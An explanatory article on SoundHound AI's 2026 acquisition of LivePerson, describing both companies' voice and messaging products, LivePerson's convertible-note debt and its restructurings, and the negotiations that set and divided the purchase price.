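# SoundHound AI's acquisition of LivePerson

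## The two companies and what they sell

On April 21, 2026, SoundHound AI, a maker of voice software in Santa Clara, California, agreed to buy LivePerson, a New York company whose software carries written messages between businesses and their customers. LivePerson's shareholders were to receive about $43 million in SoundHound stock. That was roughly $3.33 a share, according to LivePerson's *Schedule 14A* (2026), the July 9 proxy statement for the shareholder vote on the sale. LivePerson's secured lenders were to receive about $261 million, nearly all in stock and the rest in cash. The purchase closed on September 4, 2026. SoundHound AI (2026) announced that day that it had retired LivePerson's debt and that LivePerson's shares would stop trading on Nasdaq.

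Both companies sell conversational AI, software that talks or exchanges messages with people, mostly their clients' customers. SoundHound started with sound recognition and LivePerson with typed chat on websites, and most of their products still reflect those origins.

### SoundHound and the voice agent

Keyvan Mohajer, Majid Emami and James Hom founded SoundHound in 2005 under the name Melodis. Its first business was a phone app that listened to a song and named it. The app took the name SoundHound in 2009, and the company took the same name a year later. According to SoundHound AI's annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*), users have downloaded the app more than 300 million times.

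The founders had meanwhile spent ten years working on speech, largely out of public view. In 2015 they introduced Houndify, a platform on which other companies build their own voice assistants. SoundHound tells carmakers that they give up part of their brand, their users and their data if they install an assistant from a big technology company. With Houndify, the driver says "Hey Peugeot" and the carmaker decides how the assistant responds. The software can run in the car without an internet connection, in the cloud, or in a mix of the two.

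After SoundHound went public in 2022, restaurants became its second large market. Its Smart Ordering product takes food orders by phone, at kiosks and at drive-through windows. Call centres became the third, mostly through the purchase of two companies, Amelia and Interactions. SoundHound sells this market AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks, such as changing a booking, as well as answering questions. Since May 2026 it has offered the tools for building them as a platform called OASYS. SoundHound AI (2026) advertises the platform as able to improve its own agents.

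For example, a customer might call a pizzeria that uses such an agent and order two large margheritas, one without basil, to collect at eight.

The software first turns sound into words. Usually, one model estimates which speech sounds the audio contains, another estimates which words are likely to follow one another, and the software chooses the sentence that best fits both estimates. Background noise and unfamiliar accents make this harder, and SoundHound trains its models on both.

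The software then has to turn the sentence into a request a computer can act on: two items, both large, one with a change, and a collection time. Traditional voice systems finish the transcript before they start on the meaning. SoundHound AI objects that the caller may notice the extra delay, and that any word the recogniser got wrong passes straight into the interpretation. Its own method, which it calls Speech-to-Meaning, transcribes and interprets at the same time, so that a guess about the meaning can correct a guess about the words. For example, a driver who asks for Hoch Street in Dayton, Ohio, should not get directions to Hawk Street. The reasoning is plausible, but the claim that this makes SoundHound's software faster and more accurate than its rivals' is the company's own.

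SoundHound also promotes its software's ability to handle requests with exceptions. Its usual example is a user who asks for restaurants but not Chinese ones. The company says most other assistants would suggest Chinese restaurants anyway. This advantage probably matters less than it did, because general language models now handle such requests easily and SoundHound itself combines its software with outside models such as OpenAI's.

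To get orders to the kitchen, Smart Ordering connects to the restaurant's tills, where each order appears much as if an employee had keyed it in. In a larger company, the agent may need access to the customer database, booking system and payment system, and permission to change records in them. This access distinguishes an AI agent from a recorded list of answers, but setting it up takes work for each client. SoundHound also sells that work, as implementation services.

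The agent replies aloud through speech synthesis, which turns text into sound using a large stock of recorded speech. The client chooses the voice and its tone. Timing matters as much as sound quality, because people interrupt and change their minds halfway through a sentence. SoundHound's Dynamic Interaction handles this by processing fragments of speech before the speaker has finished.

A software agent may transfer a call to an employee because the caller asks for a person, or because the agent is unable or not permitted to handle the request. A good handover passes along what the caller has already said, so that the employee does not have to start over. Call centres closely track containment, the share of customer conversations that software resolves without a human, because they want to save staff time. The figure can be misleading because callers who give up and hang up have not reached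 a human either, and some call centres may count those calls as resolved while others do not.

### LivePerson and the Conversational Cloud

Robert LoCascio founded LivePerson in 1995, and the company introduced its service in November 1998, according to LivePerson's *Form 10-K* for 2025. The service let shoppers type questions about a product to an employee on the seller's website instead of telephoning and waiting. LivePerson was one of the pioneers of this kind of chat. It went public in April 2000, as the market for internet shares was collapsing, and survived. In 2011 it added a second stock listing, in Tel Aviv, which complicated the sale fifteen years later.

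Around 2015 LoCascio moved LivePerson from chat to messaging. In a chat, both sides stay at the keyboard until the matter is settled, whereas a message thread stays open and either side can reply an hour later. According to LivePerson, an employee can handle one customer at a time by telephone, two to four by chat, and dozens by messaging, because most messaging customers are doing something else at any given moment. The company says this makes labour at least twice as efficient as it is on the telephone. These are the vendor's own figures, but the mechanism is plausible.

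LivePerson sells the Conversational Cloud, which gathers a company's conversations from its website, mobile app, text messages, social media and outside messaging services, and shows them to staff in a single console. LivePerson counts nearly a billion "conversational interactions" a month on it. SoundHound AI (2026) described the same traffic as customer messages in the April 21 announcement. The figure therefore does not measure customers or finished conversations, as a single complaint about a phone bill can easily run to twenty messages.

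An omnichannel system handles phone, chat, text and social messages together and keeps the context between them. LivePerson was strong in the written channels, but it relied on a partnership with Avaya, which makes telephone systems for call centres, to offer the full omnichannel version.

The platform's main job is to decide who or what answers each message. When a mobile operator's customer writes that her bill is too high, a component called Intent Manager classifies what she wants. It does so again at every turn, because people who start with a bill often go on to something else. If the operator has a bot for billing questions, the bot replies. The operator's staff may have built it in LivePerson's Conversation Builder, which drafts automated conversations from transcripts of old ones. The bot may also come from another supplier, or use a language model from OpenAI, Microsoft or Google,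 since LivePerson built its platform to work with other companies' models.

If the matter needs a person, the platform finds an employee with the right skills and room for another conversation. That employee can see the earlier exchange. The software suggests replies, the employee picks one and edits it, and the system uses those choices to improve later suggestions. Once a type of reply reaches an accuracy level set by the client, the platform can send it without anyone checking it first. LivePerson calls all this passing back and forth "the tango". Conversation Manager, the console that does this, also monitors the tone of messages and alerts staff when a customer seems to be getting upset.

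The arrangement lets clients move work from people to software gradually, at a pace they control. According to a summary of the *LivePerson (LPSN) Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, a little over 20% of conversations on the platform used generative AI. The rest were presumably handled by staff, older scripted bots or both. LivePerson's annual report also describes an unnamed retailer that raised the productivity of its sales staff by "up to 220%" within twelve weeks, though this is a best case from a single customer.

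LivePerson's newest product, Syntrix, addresses one reason for that caution. A bot that runs on a language model can answer the same question differently on different days, and a change to the model or its instructions can break an answer that used to be right. Syntrix, which LivePerson introduced in November 2025, tests for these problems before customers notice them. Its first component, Conversation Simulator, runs an AI agent through simulated conversations to look for failures and for drift, a gradual departure from the behaviour the client approved. Companies can use the same simulations to check whether new employees are ready for real customers.

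Syntrix does not require the Conversational Cloud. According to Webull's summary of a later earnings call, LivePerson designed Syntrix to work on other platforms, including those of competitors. LivePerson could therefore sell it to businesses that did not want to replace their messaging system, though this effort was still at an early stage. John Sabino, LivePerson's chief executive, said the sales under discussion were worth "millions, not hundreds of thousands".

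### How each company earns its money

SoundHound had revenue of $168.9 million in 2025, nearly all of it from two of the three kinds of revenue it reports. Product royalties brought in $34.9 million. Makers of cars, televisions and other devices pay these royalties to build SoundHound's software into their products, based on the number of units, usage or length of time. Subscriptions brought in $133.5 million, nearly four-fifths of the total, from restaurants, call centres and other services that pay a fixed monthly fee or one based on use.

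SoundHound's management talks most hopefully about the third kind, which the company calls monetization. The idea is that a driver orders dinner by speaking to the car, the restaurant pays SoundHound for the order, and SoundHound shares the payment with the carmaker. In 2025 monetization came to $460,000, all of it from the old music app and mainly from advertisements. Restaurant orders from cars had not yet produced any revenue.

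SoundHound's revenue almost doubled in 2025. Subscriptions accounted for $77.2 million of the $84.2 million increase, and SoundHound attributes that growth to the companies it had bought. Its operating loss was $23.3 million, but would have been about $186 million without a $163.1 million accounting gain. SoundHound had promised the sellers of those companies further payments if certain revenue targets were met. During the year it lowered its estimate of what those payments would cost, mainly because its share price and the odds of hitting the targets had changed, and accounting rules count such a reduction as a gain.

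LivePerson was the larger of the two by sales, with revenue of $243.7 million in 2025, down 22% from the year before. LivePerson (2026) reported that $207.6 million of the 2025 revenue came from hosted services, mainly subscriptions to the platform. Contracts usually run for a year or more, and clients pay in advance by the month, quarter or year. Part of the hosted revenue depends on the number of interactions. The remaining $36 million or so came from professional services, in which LivePerson employees set up the software, train clients' staff and advise on how to run it. Clients pay for Syntrix according to how much they use it.

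LivePerson relies on large accounts. Its average enterprise or mid-sized client brought in $680,000 of recurring revenue in 2025, and no client accounted for as much as a tenth of the total. The company is therefore protected against the loss of any one client, but would still have a lot of revenue to replace each time one left.

### What a buyer pays for a company in debt

On June 30, 2025, SoundHound shares held by outside investors were worth about $3.58 billion, and LivePerson shares held by outside investors were worth about $85 million. Expectations of growth explain part of that gap. Debt explains a good deal more, because the value of a company's shares is roughly the value of its business minus its debt.

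Equity value is what a buyer pays for a company's shares. Enterprise value is that price plus what the buyer pays to settle the company's debt, minus the company's cash. The cash is subtracted because the buyer gets it.

An invented software company has 10 million shares, $20 million in the bank and $100 million of debt, of which $60 million is owed to first-lien lenders and $40 million to second-lien lenders. A lien is a legal claim on a borrower's assets. First-lien lenders are paid in full before second-lien lenders receive anything, and shareholders are paid last. The table shows how much each group would receive, in millions of dollars, under two estimates of the business's value.

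| | Business worth $90 million | Business worth $60 million |
|---|---|---|
| Business plus $20 million of cash | 110 | 80 |
| First-lien lenders, owed 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Second-lien lenders, owed 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Shareholders | 10 | 0 |

In the first case, the equity is worth $10 million, or $1 a share, and the enterprise value is $10 million plus $100 million minus $20 million, which is again $90 million. In the second, the business loses a third of its value and the shareholders lose everything, while the first-lien lenders lose nothing. Because shareholders are paid last, debt can turn a modest change in the value of the business into a large change in the value of their shares.

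Real sales do not always follow the table. A merger usually needs shareholder approval, and LivePerson's required the votes of a majority of all outstanding shares. Shareholders who would receive nothing have little reason to vote for a deal. If it fails, the company may go bankrupt, which costs money and drives away customers, so lenders sometimes accept less than they are owed and leave something for the shareholders. In the second case above, the second-lien lenders might take $15 million and let the shareholders have $5 million. The enterprise value is still $60 million, because it is calculated from what the buyer pays the lenders, not what the company owed them.

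In April SoundHound AI put LivePerson's enterprise value at $250 million, after what it called "significant discounts" on the debt. The shares cost about $43 million, the settlement with secured lenders about $261 million, and some $20 million of other notes still had to be repaid. Subtracting the $74 million of cash that SoundHound expected LivePerson to have leaves about $250 million.

Those other notes were convertible notes, which are loans that the lender may exchange for a fixed number of the borrower's shares. Suppose the invented company had also sold a $1,000 note that its holder could exchange for 20 shares. If the shares rise to $80, the holder takes the shares, worth $1,600, and the company doesn't have to repay the loan in cash. If they trade at $1, the 20 shares are worth $20, and the holder will want the $1,000 back. Lenders accept very low interest, sometimes none, in return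 for the chance of a gain. The danger for the borrower is that it has to repay the debt in cash when its shares have done badly and new lenders are hard to find.

LivePerson originally borrowed $517.5 million through unsecured convertible notes that paid 0% interest and fell due in December 2026. Because the notes were unsecured, their holders ranked behind any lenders with a lien on the company's assets but ahead of its shareholders.

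## LivePerson's debt and SoundHound's first approaches, to August 2025

LivePerson sold the 2026 convertible notes in December 2020, during the pandemic. People were messaging companies they would once have visited or telephoned, and investors expected LivePerson to benefit. Its shares rose almost fivefold from their low at the start of the pandemic. In February 2021 the company was worth $4.7 billion, according to *Down 94% from the peak*, an article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes.

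Because of those hopes, LivePerson could issue the notes without paying interest. LivePerson (2020) announced that holders could exchange each $1,000 note for 13.2933 shares. That was worth doing only if the shares rose above $75.23, 42.5% more than their price at the time. LivePerson set aside about $40 million of the proceeds for capped calls, contracts with banks that would limit the dilution of existing shareholders if the price went that high. The rest was for general purposes, possibly including acquisitions. LivePerson ended 2020 with $654.2 million in cash, up from $176.5 million a year earlier.

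The shares never reached $75.23. Their record was about $70, according to CTech's late-2024 article *Pandemic high to deep decline*. Noteholders therefore had no reason to take shares, and LivePerson would have to repay the $517.5 million in cash by December 2026.

Share prices from those years must be multiplied by 15 to compare them with the $3.33 a share of the 2026 sale, because LivePerson combined every 15 of its shares into one in October 2025. The record of $70 is therefore equivalent to about $1,050.

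### Why revenue fell

LivePerson's revenue grew 10% in 2022, then fell 22% in each of the next three years. The table shows its results in millions of dollars.

| Year | Revenue | Change | Net loss | Cash at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 469.6 | | 125 | 523.5 |
| 2022 | 514.8 | +10% | 225.7 | 392.2 |
| 2023 | 402.0 | −22% | 100.4 | 212.9 |
| 2024 | 312.5 | −22% | 134.3 | 183.2 |
| 2025 | 243.7 | −22% | 67.2 | 95.0 |

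LivePerson's revenue grew by $45 million in 2022, but about $35 million of that came from professional services, mainly work on a platform for a joint venture called Claire, according to its annual report for 2023. Most of the rest came from three software companies that LivePerson had bought in 2021. Revenue that depends on how much clients use its own platform was already falling, by $21.7 million that year. Globes reports that analysts had noticed a drop in contracts with new customers as early as 2020 and 2021, when demand should have been at its strongest.

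In March 2023, LivePerson forecast revenue of $395 million to $410 million for the year, well short of the $551 million analysts had expected. Its shares fell 58% in a day, leaving the company with a market value of about $310 million, well below what it owed on the notes. The shares soon fell to $3.66. At that price, the 13.2933 shares that a $1,000 note could be converted into were worth less than $50.

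Revenue for 2023 was $402.0 million, $112.8 million less than the year before. More than half of that drop came from two changes that had little to do with clients leaving. In March 2023 LivePerson sold Kasamba, an online service where people pay to chat with experts, which removed about $30 million of revenue. The work for Claire also largely ended, which removed another $34.9 million. Without Kasamba and Claire, revenue would have fallen by roughly 11%.

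That 11% was the more worrying part because it came from the main business. Usage-based revenue fell by $40.8 million. Some clients cancelled, often at shorter notice than before, and others renewed for less (a "downsell"). LivePerson's proxy statement attributes the whole 22% decline mainly to cancellations, downsells and competition. That explanation is too simple for 2023, when a large disposal also reduced revenue, but it fits 2025, when there was no such disposal and LivePerson again mainly blamed cancellations and smaller renewals.

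Meanwhile, the board changed LivePerson's management. Starboard Value, an investment fund that buys stakes in companies and presses them to change, had raised its holding to nearly 10% in March 2023. It blamed LivePerson's leaders rather than the market for the share price. Founder Robert LoCascio left, and John Sabino became chief executive in January 2024.

When Sabino took over, LivePerson had $212.9 million in cash, much less than the notes had raised, and $517.5 million to repay in under three years. It had spent $149.7 million in 2023 buying back older notes due in 2024, and losses and acquisitions had used up much of the rest of the proceeds. In February, LivePerson (2024) forecast that revenue would fall another 20% to 24% that year.

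### How the debt put off customers

According to the proxy statement, LivePerson began losing business over its 2026 convertible notes well before they fell due. In the first quarter of 2024, large clients and prospective clients repeatedly asked how it would repay the notes, and more and more of them hesitated to renew or sign contracts.

They had reason to be cautious. A bank that adopts a messaging platform has to connect it to its customer records, build bots for it and train its staff, and would have to repeat that work if the supplier failed. LivePerson's contracts usually ran for twelve months, with no obligation to renew, and clients could end some of them on 30 to 90 days' notice, so little stopped a worried client from waiting or moving to a rival.

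Each client that did so made the problem worse, because LivePerson had less revenue from which to save for the repayment and a new lender would have had a smaller business to lend against. This gave the next client more reason for doubt. The damage took time to show because LivePerson records a subscription's revenue over the life of the contract.

Spending by existing clients fits this account. LivePerson measures how much its larger clients spend compared with a year earlier, counting upgrades, reductions and departures, and aims for 105% to 115%. The figure was within that range in 2022, then fell to about 95% in 2023, 82% in 2024 and 78% in 2025.

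They would also fit a simpler explanation, that LivePerson's product was losing ground. Language models became widely available in the same years, and LivePerson's annual report for 2025 lists as competitors both start-ups built around them and clients that develop their own systems. LivePerson wrote in its 2023 report that the newest models could build a bot in minutes, which let it cut the staff who used to build bots. The same models presumably let some clients manage without LivePerson. However, Globes' *LivePerson to delist from TASE* (2026) points out that the company's decline began before fear of AI brought down software shares generally.

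LivePerson's debt probably did drive business away, though it is unclear how much of the lost revenue it explains. Clients don't want to depend on a supplier that may go bankrupt, and LivePerson had already given this explanation in its annual report, before the sale was agreed. But the company had some reason to stress the debt, since refinancing or a sale can remove debt more easily than it can fix a product. The proxy statement, which repeated the explanation, was also meant to persuade shareholders to accept a sale.

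### The Lynrock exchange

In March 2024 LivePerson hired the investment bank Lazard to look for ways to refinance the notes. Two months later it reached an agreement with their largest holder, the investment fund Lynrock Lake.

Lynrock exchanged $146 million of LivePerson's 2026 convertible notes for $100 million of new first-lien notes, or about 68 cents on the dollar. It also agreed to lend LivePerson up to $100 million in cash, half immediately and half within six months, in return for the same amount of first-lien notes. LivePerson borrowed the full amount and so owed Lynrock $200 million. LivePerson (2024) said the exchange would capture some of the trading discount on its old notes, postpone repayment and raise money to reduce its debt further.

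Lynrock reduced its risk by swapping unsecured notes for first-lien ones, which ranked ahead of the remaining 2026 convertible notes. According to the proxy statement, about $360 million of those convertible notes remained. Subtracting the notes Lynrock swapped from the original issue gives $371.5 million, so LivePerson had presumably retired some others separately.

The new loan was expensive. According to LivePerson's *Form 8-K* (2024), interest started at 10.83% a year, rose to 11.375% once Lynrock had lent the second half, and would reach 13% in December 2026. LivePerson paid less than half of the interest in cash and added the rest to the loan. After Lynrock lent the second half, the added interest was 7% a year, or about $14 million on $200 million of notes. LivePerson also had to keep at least $60 million in cash at all times.

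Lynrock also received warrants, which gave it the right to buy about 11% of the company at a fixed price of $0.75 a share ($11.25 after the reverse split) at any time over ten years.

Two further terms shaped LivePerson's decisions over the next two years. The first-lien notes were due in June 2029, but the date would move up to September 15, 2026 if more than $60 million of the 2026 convertible notes were still outstanding then. In that case, LivePerson would also have to pay the interest that Lynrock would have earned up to 2029, discounted to its value at the time. The earlier date protected Lynrock from the risk that LivePerson would spend its cash repaying lower-ranking lenders in December 2026, two and a half years before Lynrock was due to be repaid. It also gave LivePerson three months less to deal with about $300 million of old notes.

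The other term was a make-whole premium, an extra payment owed to a lender who gets its money back early. If another company took over LivePerson, Lynrock could demand full repayment plus 66% of the interest still to come until June 2029, again discounted. In the summer of 2024, the premium on the first $150 million of notes would have been about $58 million, by a rough calculation that ignores compounding and discounting. A few months later, CTech valued all of LivePerson's shares at $62.8 million.

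### SoundHound's approaches in 2024

Keyvan Mohajer, SoundHound's chief executive, first contacted Sabino about a possible deal in March 2024, the same month LivePerson hired Lazard. Sabino acknowledged the message, but the talks went no further. The proxy statement gives no reason, though it may be that Sabino had been in the job for about two months and the refinancing was just starting.

The two companies held introductory talks in June and July. On July 24 SoundHound sent a non-binding indication of interest, in which it proposed to pay in its own shares but named no price.

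LivePerson's board discussed the letter two days later and saw that the first-lien notes would make a deal difficult. A takeover would let Lynrock demand repayment in cash, with the make-whole premium, but SoundHound was offering shares and would have to raise the cash elsewhere. It would also acquire a company with about $360 million of 2026 convertible notes. LivePerson's managers explained the repayment clause to SoundHound, which asked for time to work out how to meet it. The two sides then suspended the talks.

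The refinancing was meant to keep LivePerson independent, but it had made the company harder to sell and had not fixed its business. According to the proxy statement, the exchange reassured some clients, but others still doubted that LivePerson could repay the rest of the notes.

### The letter of July 2025

Early in 2025 LivePerson opened talks with a group that held about 95% of the remaining 2026 convertible notes. Detailed negotiations began in May and lasted several months.

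LivePerson's managers returned to SoundHound in June, while those negotiations were under way. On July 16 both companies and their advisers discussed what a buyer might do about the debt. Five days later SoundHound sent LivePerson's board a letter of intent, still non-binding but this time with prices:

- LivePerson's shareholders would receive SoundHound shares worth 20% more than LivePerson's closing price on July 16. That price was $14.40 after adjustment for the reverse split, so the offer came to $17.28 a share.
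- The holders of the 2026 convertible notes would receive 40% of what LivePerson owed them, in cash. On $360 million of notes, that was $144 million.
- Lynrock would receive the full face value of its first-lien notes, either in cash and SoundHound shares or in new SoundHound debt. It would receive no make-whole premium.

SoundHound made all of this subject to a closer examination of LivePerson's business and accounts. It was also willing to discuss a different split between shareholders and noteholders. In return for going ahead, it wanted LivePerson not to negotiate with anyone else for 45 days.

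The proxy statement gives several reasons for the board's decision not to pursue the proposal in the letter. The proposal was preliminary, and SoundHound could still change the price or withdraw. It also depended on large sacrifices by lenders who had not agreed to them. The 45 days of exclusivity would have forced LivePerson to break off talks with the noteholders just as the two sides approached final terms, and the board feared that it could not revive the talks. Clients were also still holding back because of the debt.

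The point about the lenders is the strongest. Lynrock had a contractual right to the make-whole premium, which was more than $60 million by July 2025 under the rough method used above, and it had little reason to give that up readily. The other noteholders were close to an agreement that would give them new notes, some cash and a large part of the company.

LivePerson's need for haste is less certain. No repayment was imminent, because the early-maturity clause would not take effect for another fourteen months, so the pressure came from clients and from the risk that the talks would fail. The proxy statement mentions no attempt to put SoundHound's terms to the noteholders, though LivePerson was already negotiating with nearly all of them. Some noteholders might have preferred 40 cents in cash to a larger nominal sum that depended on LivePerson's future. The only detailed account is the board's,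 written a year later, when the board had to explain a much lower price to shareholders.

On July 29 LivePerson told SoundHound that it would not take the letter further until after its August results.

### The August 2025 exchange

On August 11, LivePerson and the noteholders signed an agreement to exchange $341.1 million of 2026 convertible notes for $45 million in cash, $115 million of new second-lien notes and 39% of LivePerson's shares, counting shares that could be issued under warrants and similar rights. The second-lien notes paid 10% interest and were due in December 2029.

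LivePerson did not have enough authorised shares to issue the full 39% at once, so it gave the noteholders part of it as preferred stock, which would convert to ordinary shares if shareholders voted to raise the limit. Without that approval, the preferred stock would earn a dividend of 15% a year, rising to 20% after the first year (LivePerson, 2025). Even shareholders who disliked the dilution therefore had a good reason to vote for the increase. The exchange closed on September 12, and the preferred stock converted in October.

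John Collins, LivePerson's finance chief, called the exchange the successful culmination of a strategy and said that it reduced debt by $226 million and captured a discount of $181 million for shareholders. LivePerson replaced $341.1 million of notes with $115 million of new ones, which reduced its debt by $226.1 million, and subtracting the $45 million it paid in cash leaves $181.1 million. But the second figure leaves out the value of the new shares, which amounted to 39% of the company. LivePerson's 2025 accounts describe the exchange as a "troubled debt restructuring" and show a gain of only $27.7 million, because accounting rules include the new shares in the price and, for a borrower in difficulty, the future interest on the new notes.

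The exchange solved the most urgent problem. It left about $20 million of the 2026 convertible notes outstanding, well under the $60 million limit, so the first-lien notes would no longer fall due early. But it also replaced debt that cost nothing until 2026 with debt that cost 10% a year. LivePerson's interest expense rose from $14.5 million in 2024 to $31.5 million in 2025, while its revenue kept falling.

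By the end of 2025 there was little sign that the exchange had brought clients back, which suggests that fear of the 2026 repayment was not the main thing keeping them away. LivePerson's annual report for 2025 still named doubts about its financial stability as the main reason for slow renewals and new sales, even though the notes that had first caused those doubts were nearly gone. Clients may have remained doubtful because of the new debt and shrinking revenue. New business was already scarce when LivePerson signed the exchange. LivePerson (2025) reported three contracts with new customers for the second quarter, compared with 16 in the last quarter of 2023.

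Collins had also said the exchange gave LivePerson until 2029 to carry out its strategy. Within a month, the board had asked Lazard to look for a buyer.

### Comparing $17.28 with $3.33

SoundHound's letter of July 2025 implied a price of $17.28 for each LivePerson share. In April 2026 it agreed to pay about $3.33, or 81% less. The $17.28 was never a firm price, and each share represented a much larger part of the company in July 2025 than in April 2026, so the difference between the two prices does not measure what the board's decision cost shareholders.

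The offer could have shrunk before closing. SoundHound had so far studied only LivePerson's public filings, and might have lowered the price after a closer look. It was to pay in its own shares, whose price could change before closing. Most importantly, the shareholders' part depended on how much the lenders would give up. If the holders of the convertible notes had insisted on 50% of what they were owed instead of 40%, the cost would have risen by $36 million. SoundHound might have paid that itself, but if it had taken the money from the shareholders' part, they would have received about $6 a share less. Paying Lynrock's make-whole premium from their part as well would have used up most of what was left.

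LivePerson's share count rose from about 6.1 million at the end of 2024, adjusted for the reverse split, to about 12 million a year later, mainly because of the August exchange. At $17.28 each, 6.1 million shares come to about $105 million. The 2026 agreement valued all the shares at about $43 million, about 59% less. The price per share fell considerably more because the total was divided among nearly twice as many shares, a large part of which belonged to former noteholders.

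## The search for a buyer, September 2025 to April 2026

LivePerson's board began looking for a buyer the same week the exchange with the noteholders closed. On September 8, 2025, LivePerson extended Lazard's assignment to cover a possible sale of the company. The next day Lazard showed the directors a list of possible buyers that included SoundHound. Earlier that year LivePerson's managers had held informal talks with two other companies, but neither made an offer.

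According to LivePerson's proxy statement, Lazard contacted 66 possible buyers between September and the end of January. Some were companies that might combine LivePerson with their own business. Others were financial sponsors, investment firms that buy companies mainly to resell them at a profit. Seventeen of the 66, including SoundHound, signed confidentiality agreements, which gave them access to LivePerson's unpublished business and financial data. Lazard asked for initial written offers by November 20.

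### No written offers by the deadline

No formal offers arrived, and Lazard told the board that it expected none. One party had orally named a price for the whole company, subject to a closer look at the business, but it was well below the face value of LivePerson's debt. Three others told Lazard that they did not intend to make a formal offer but wanted to be told if LivePerson received a credible one from someone else.

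The debt probably put off many buyers. Anyone who thought the business was worth less than its debt would have to persuade the lenders to accept less than they were owed and still leave something for the shareholders. This would take months and incur large fees. A buyer who waited might pay less if LivePerson went bankrupt. The three parties that asked for news of other offers may have been waiting to see what happened.

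SoundHound missed the deadline too. Lazard had told SoundHound and its bank, Barclays, about the sale on September 12. In October Lazard asked whether SoundHound's interest was genuine, and two weeks later it asked again. Managers from SoundHound and LivePerson met on November 18, and SoundHound then asked about LivePerson's largest customers. On January 1 Lazard encouraged SoundHound to put its terms in writing. After so many reminders, SoundHound may well have guessed that it had little competition.

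### SoundHound's letter of January 2026

On January 21, 2026, SoundHound sent a new non-binding letter of intent offering $3.75 per LivePerson share, 25% more than the previous day's closing price but far less than the $17.28 it had proposed in July. That came to about $48 million for 12.8 million shares, including any LivePerson might have to issue under options and staff awards. Lynrock would receive $200 million for its first-lien notes and the second-lien noteholders would receive $90 million, all in SoundHound shares. Holders of the remaining 2026 convertible notes would receive the full $20.1 million in cash.

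These payments total about $358 million. SoundHound required LivePerson to have at least $74 million in cash at closing, and subtracting that gives an enterprise value of $284 million.

LivePerson owed about $357 million in principal on all its notes, almost exactly the total SoundHound was offering. The noteholders could have claimed nearly all of the offer, even without the make-whole premium. SoundHound set aside $48 million for the shareholders, which left the secured noteholders with $290 million of the roughly $337 million in principal they were owed. SoundHound was willing to discuss a different split, but wanted LivePerson to negotiate with no one else for 45 days.

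The board had rejected the same condition in July, but in January it had no comparable alternative to protect. Lazard had approached more potential buyers since November but found no new interest. On January 22 the directors authorised talks with SoundHound and the secured noteholders, and a small group of directors began working closely with management on both sets of talks.

Lazard also went back to the four parties that had responded in November, told them LivePerson now had an offer, and asked whether they would bid. All four declined. Three said any offer from them would have been worth only about $150 million to $200 million.

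Even at $200 million, a buyer could have distributed only $274 million, including the same $74 million of cash in the company. That would have been about $83 million less than the principal owed to the lenders on the notes, so under the usual order of payment, the shareholders would have received nothing.

### Dividing $284 million

The secured noteholders asked for a total of $63 million more than SoundHound had offered. Lynrock wanted about $238 million, and the second-lien noteholders wanted about $115 million, the full face value of the notes they had received in the exchange. LivePerson passed these requests on to SoundHound on February 2, and SoundHound rejected them.

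SoundHound kept negotiating but did not raise its price, so any gain for one group had to come from another. On February 24 LivePerson's managers and the noteholders reached a tentative agreement. Lynrock would still receive $200 million, the second-lien noteholders' payment would rise from $90 million to $95 million, and the shareholders' payment would fall from $48 million to about $43 million. The shareholders' payment would also be capped at 20% above the market value of their shares just before the announcement.

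Second-lien noteholders who still held the LivePerson shares they had received in the 2025 exchange had a reason not to press shareholders to accept too little, because a lower share price would offset part of their gain as lenders. Lynrock had less to lose from a low share price, since its warrants let it buy LivePerson shares at $11.25 and were of no use at $3.75. But it still needed the shareholders to approve the sale.

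The two companies also had to decide who would bear the risk of a change in SoundHound's share price. In January SoundHound had proposed setting the number of shares it would issue before the companies signed the merger agreement, so LivePerson's shareholders and lenders would receive less value if the price fell before closing. In March SoundHound proposed basing the number on its average share price over ten trading days shortly before closing. If the price fell, SoundHound would issue more shares so that they received the same value. To limit how many shares SoundHound might have to issue, the companies agreed on a collar, under which the number would stop adjusting if the average price was more than 25% above or below a reference price.

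The parties exchanged several drafts of the letter between March 4 and March 9. SoundHound reserved the right to reduce its price before signing the merger agreement if it expected LivePerson to have less than $74 million in cash at closing. LivePerson proposed that the second-lien noteholders benefit if it bought back the remaining convertible notes at a discount or ended up with more cash than required.

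LivePerson's managers then concluded that further bargaining might drive SoundHound away, and both companies signed the letter on March 9. LivePerson had negotiated the exclusivity period down from 45 days to 30, but it would renew automatically while talks continued, unless either side gave notice to end it.

### The lost customer and the lower price

SoundHound began examining LivePerson's records in detail on March 16. The financial part of the examination concentrated on customer turnover and LivePerson's monthly cash forecasts. On March 17, SoundHound sent its first draft of the merger agreement, which let it change the price until it had finished the examination.

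On April 1 LivePerson told SoundHound that a large customer had given notice that it would not renew its contract. On April 14 LivePerson supplied figures showing that it had lost more business in the first quarter than it had forecast to SoundHound. Barclays told Lazard the same day that SoundHound was lowering the enterprise value from $284 million to $250 million, a 12% cut.

LivePerson's May results looked better than this suggests. Quartr's *LivePerson (LPSN) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026) puts revenue for the quarter at $57.0 million, 12% less than a year earlier. LivePerson had forecast $53 million to $55 million, according to Quartr's *LivePerson (LPSN) Q4 2025 earnings summary*. LivePerson (2026) also reported that its cash rose from $95.0 million to $101.5 million over the quarter.

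The published results did not yet reflect all the customer losses, because much of the lost revenue would disappear only in later quarters, as contracts ran out. *LivePerson Q1 FY26 revenue drops 12% to $57 million*, a May 2026 report on Webull, notes that renewals and new sales had come in more slowly than management expected. Management blamed customers' doubts about LivePerson's finances and the time large companies take to decide on expensive AI products.

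The $34 million price cut looks large for the loss of a single customer. SoundHound's original price was about 1.4 times the revenue LivePerson expected for 2026, and at that ratio the cut corresponds to about $24 million of annual revenue. No customer accounted for as much as a tenth of LivePerson's $243.7 million in revenue in 2025. SoundHound was therefore probably also reacting to the other losses, and perhaps expected more. It was also in a strong position to ask for a lower price because LivePerson had no other bidder.

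LivePerson's cash position made it risky to turn down a sale. Its managers' forecasts imply that the business would use about $6 million in cash between April and December 2026, before interest. Repaying the convertible notes in December would take another $20 million. That would leave about $75 million of its $101.5 million in cash, from which it also had to pay interest on its secured notes. Lynrock's loan required it to keep at least $60 million at all times. LivePerson could probably have carried on for a while without a sale, but it had little room for further customer losses.

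### Who absorbed the $34 million cut

The secured noteholders absorbed the whole cut. In talks between April 15 and April 18, they agreed to accept $34 million less, but demanded two things in return:

- The shareholders' payment could not exceed the market value of their shares immediately before the announcement. If that value was below $43 million, the noteholders would receive the difference.
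- If LivePerson had less cash at closing than the agreement required, the shareholders alone would bear the shortfall.

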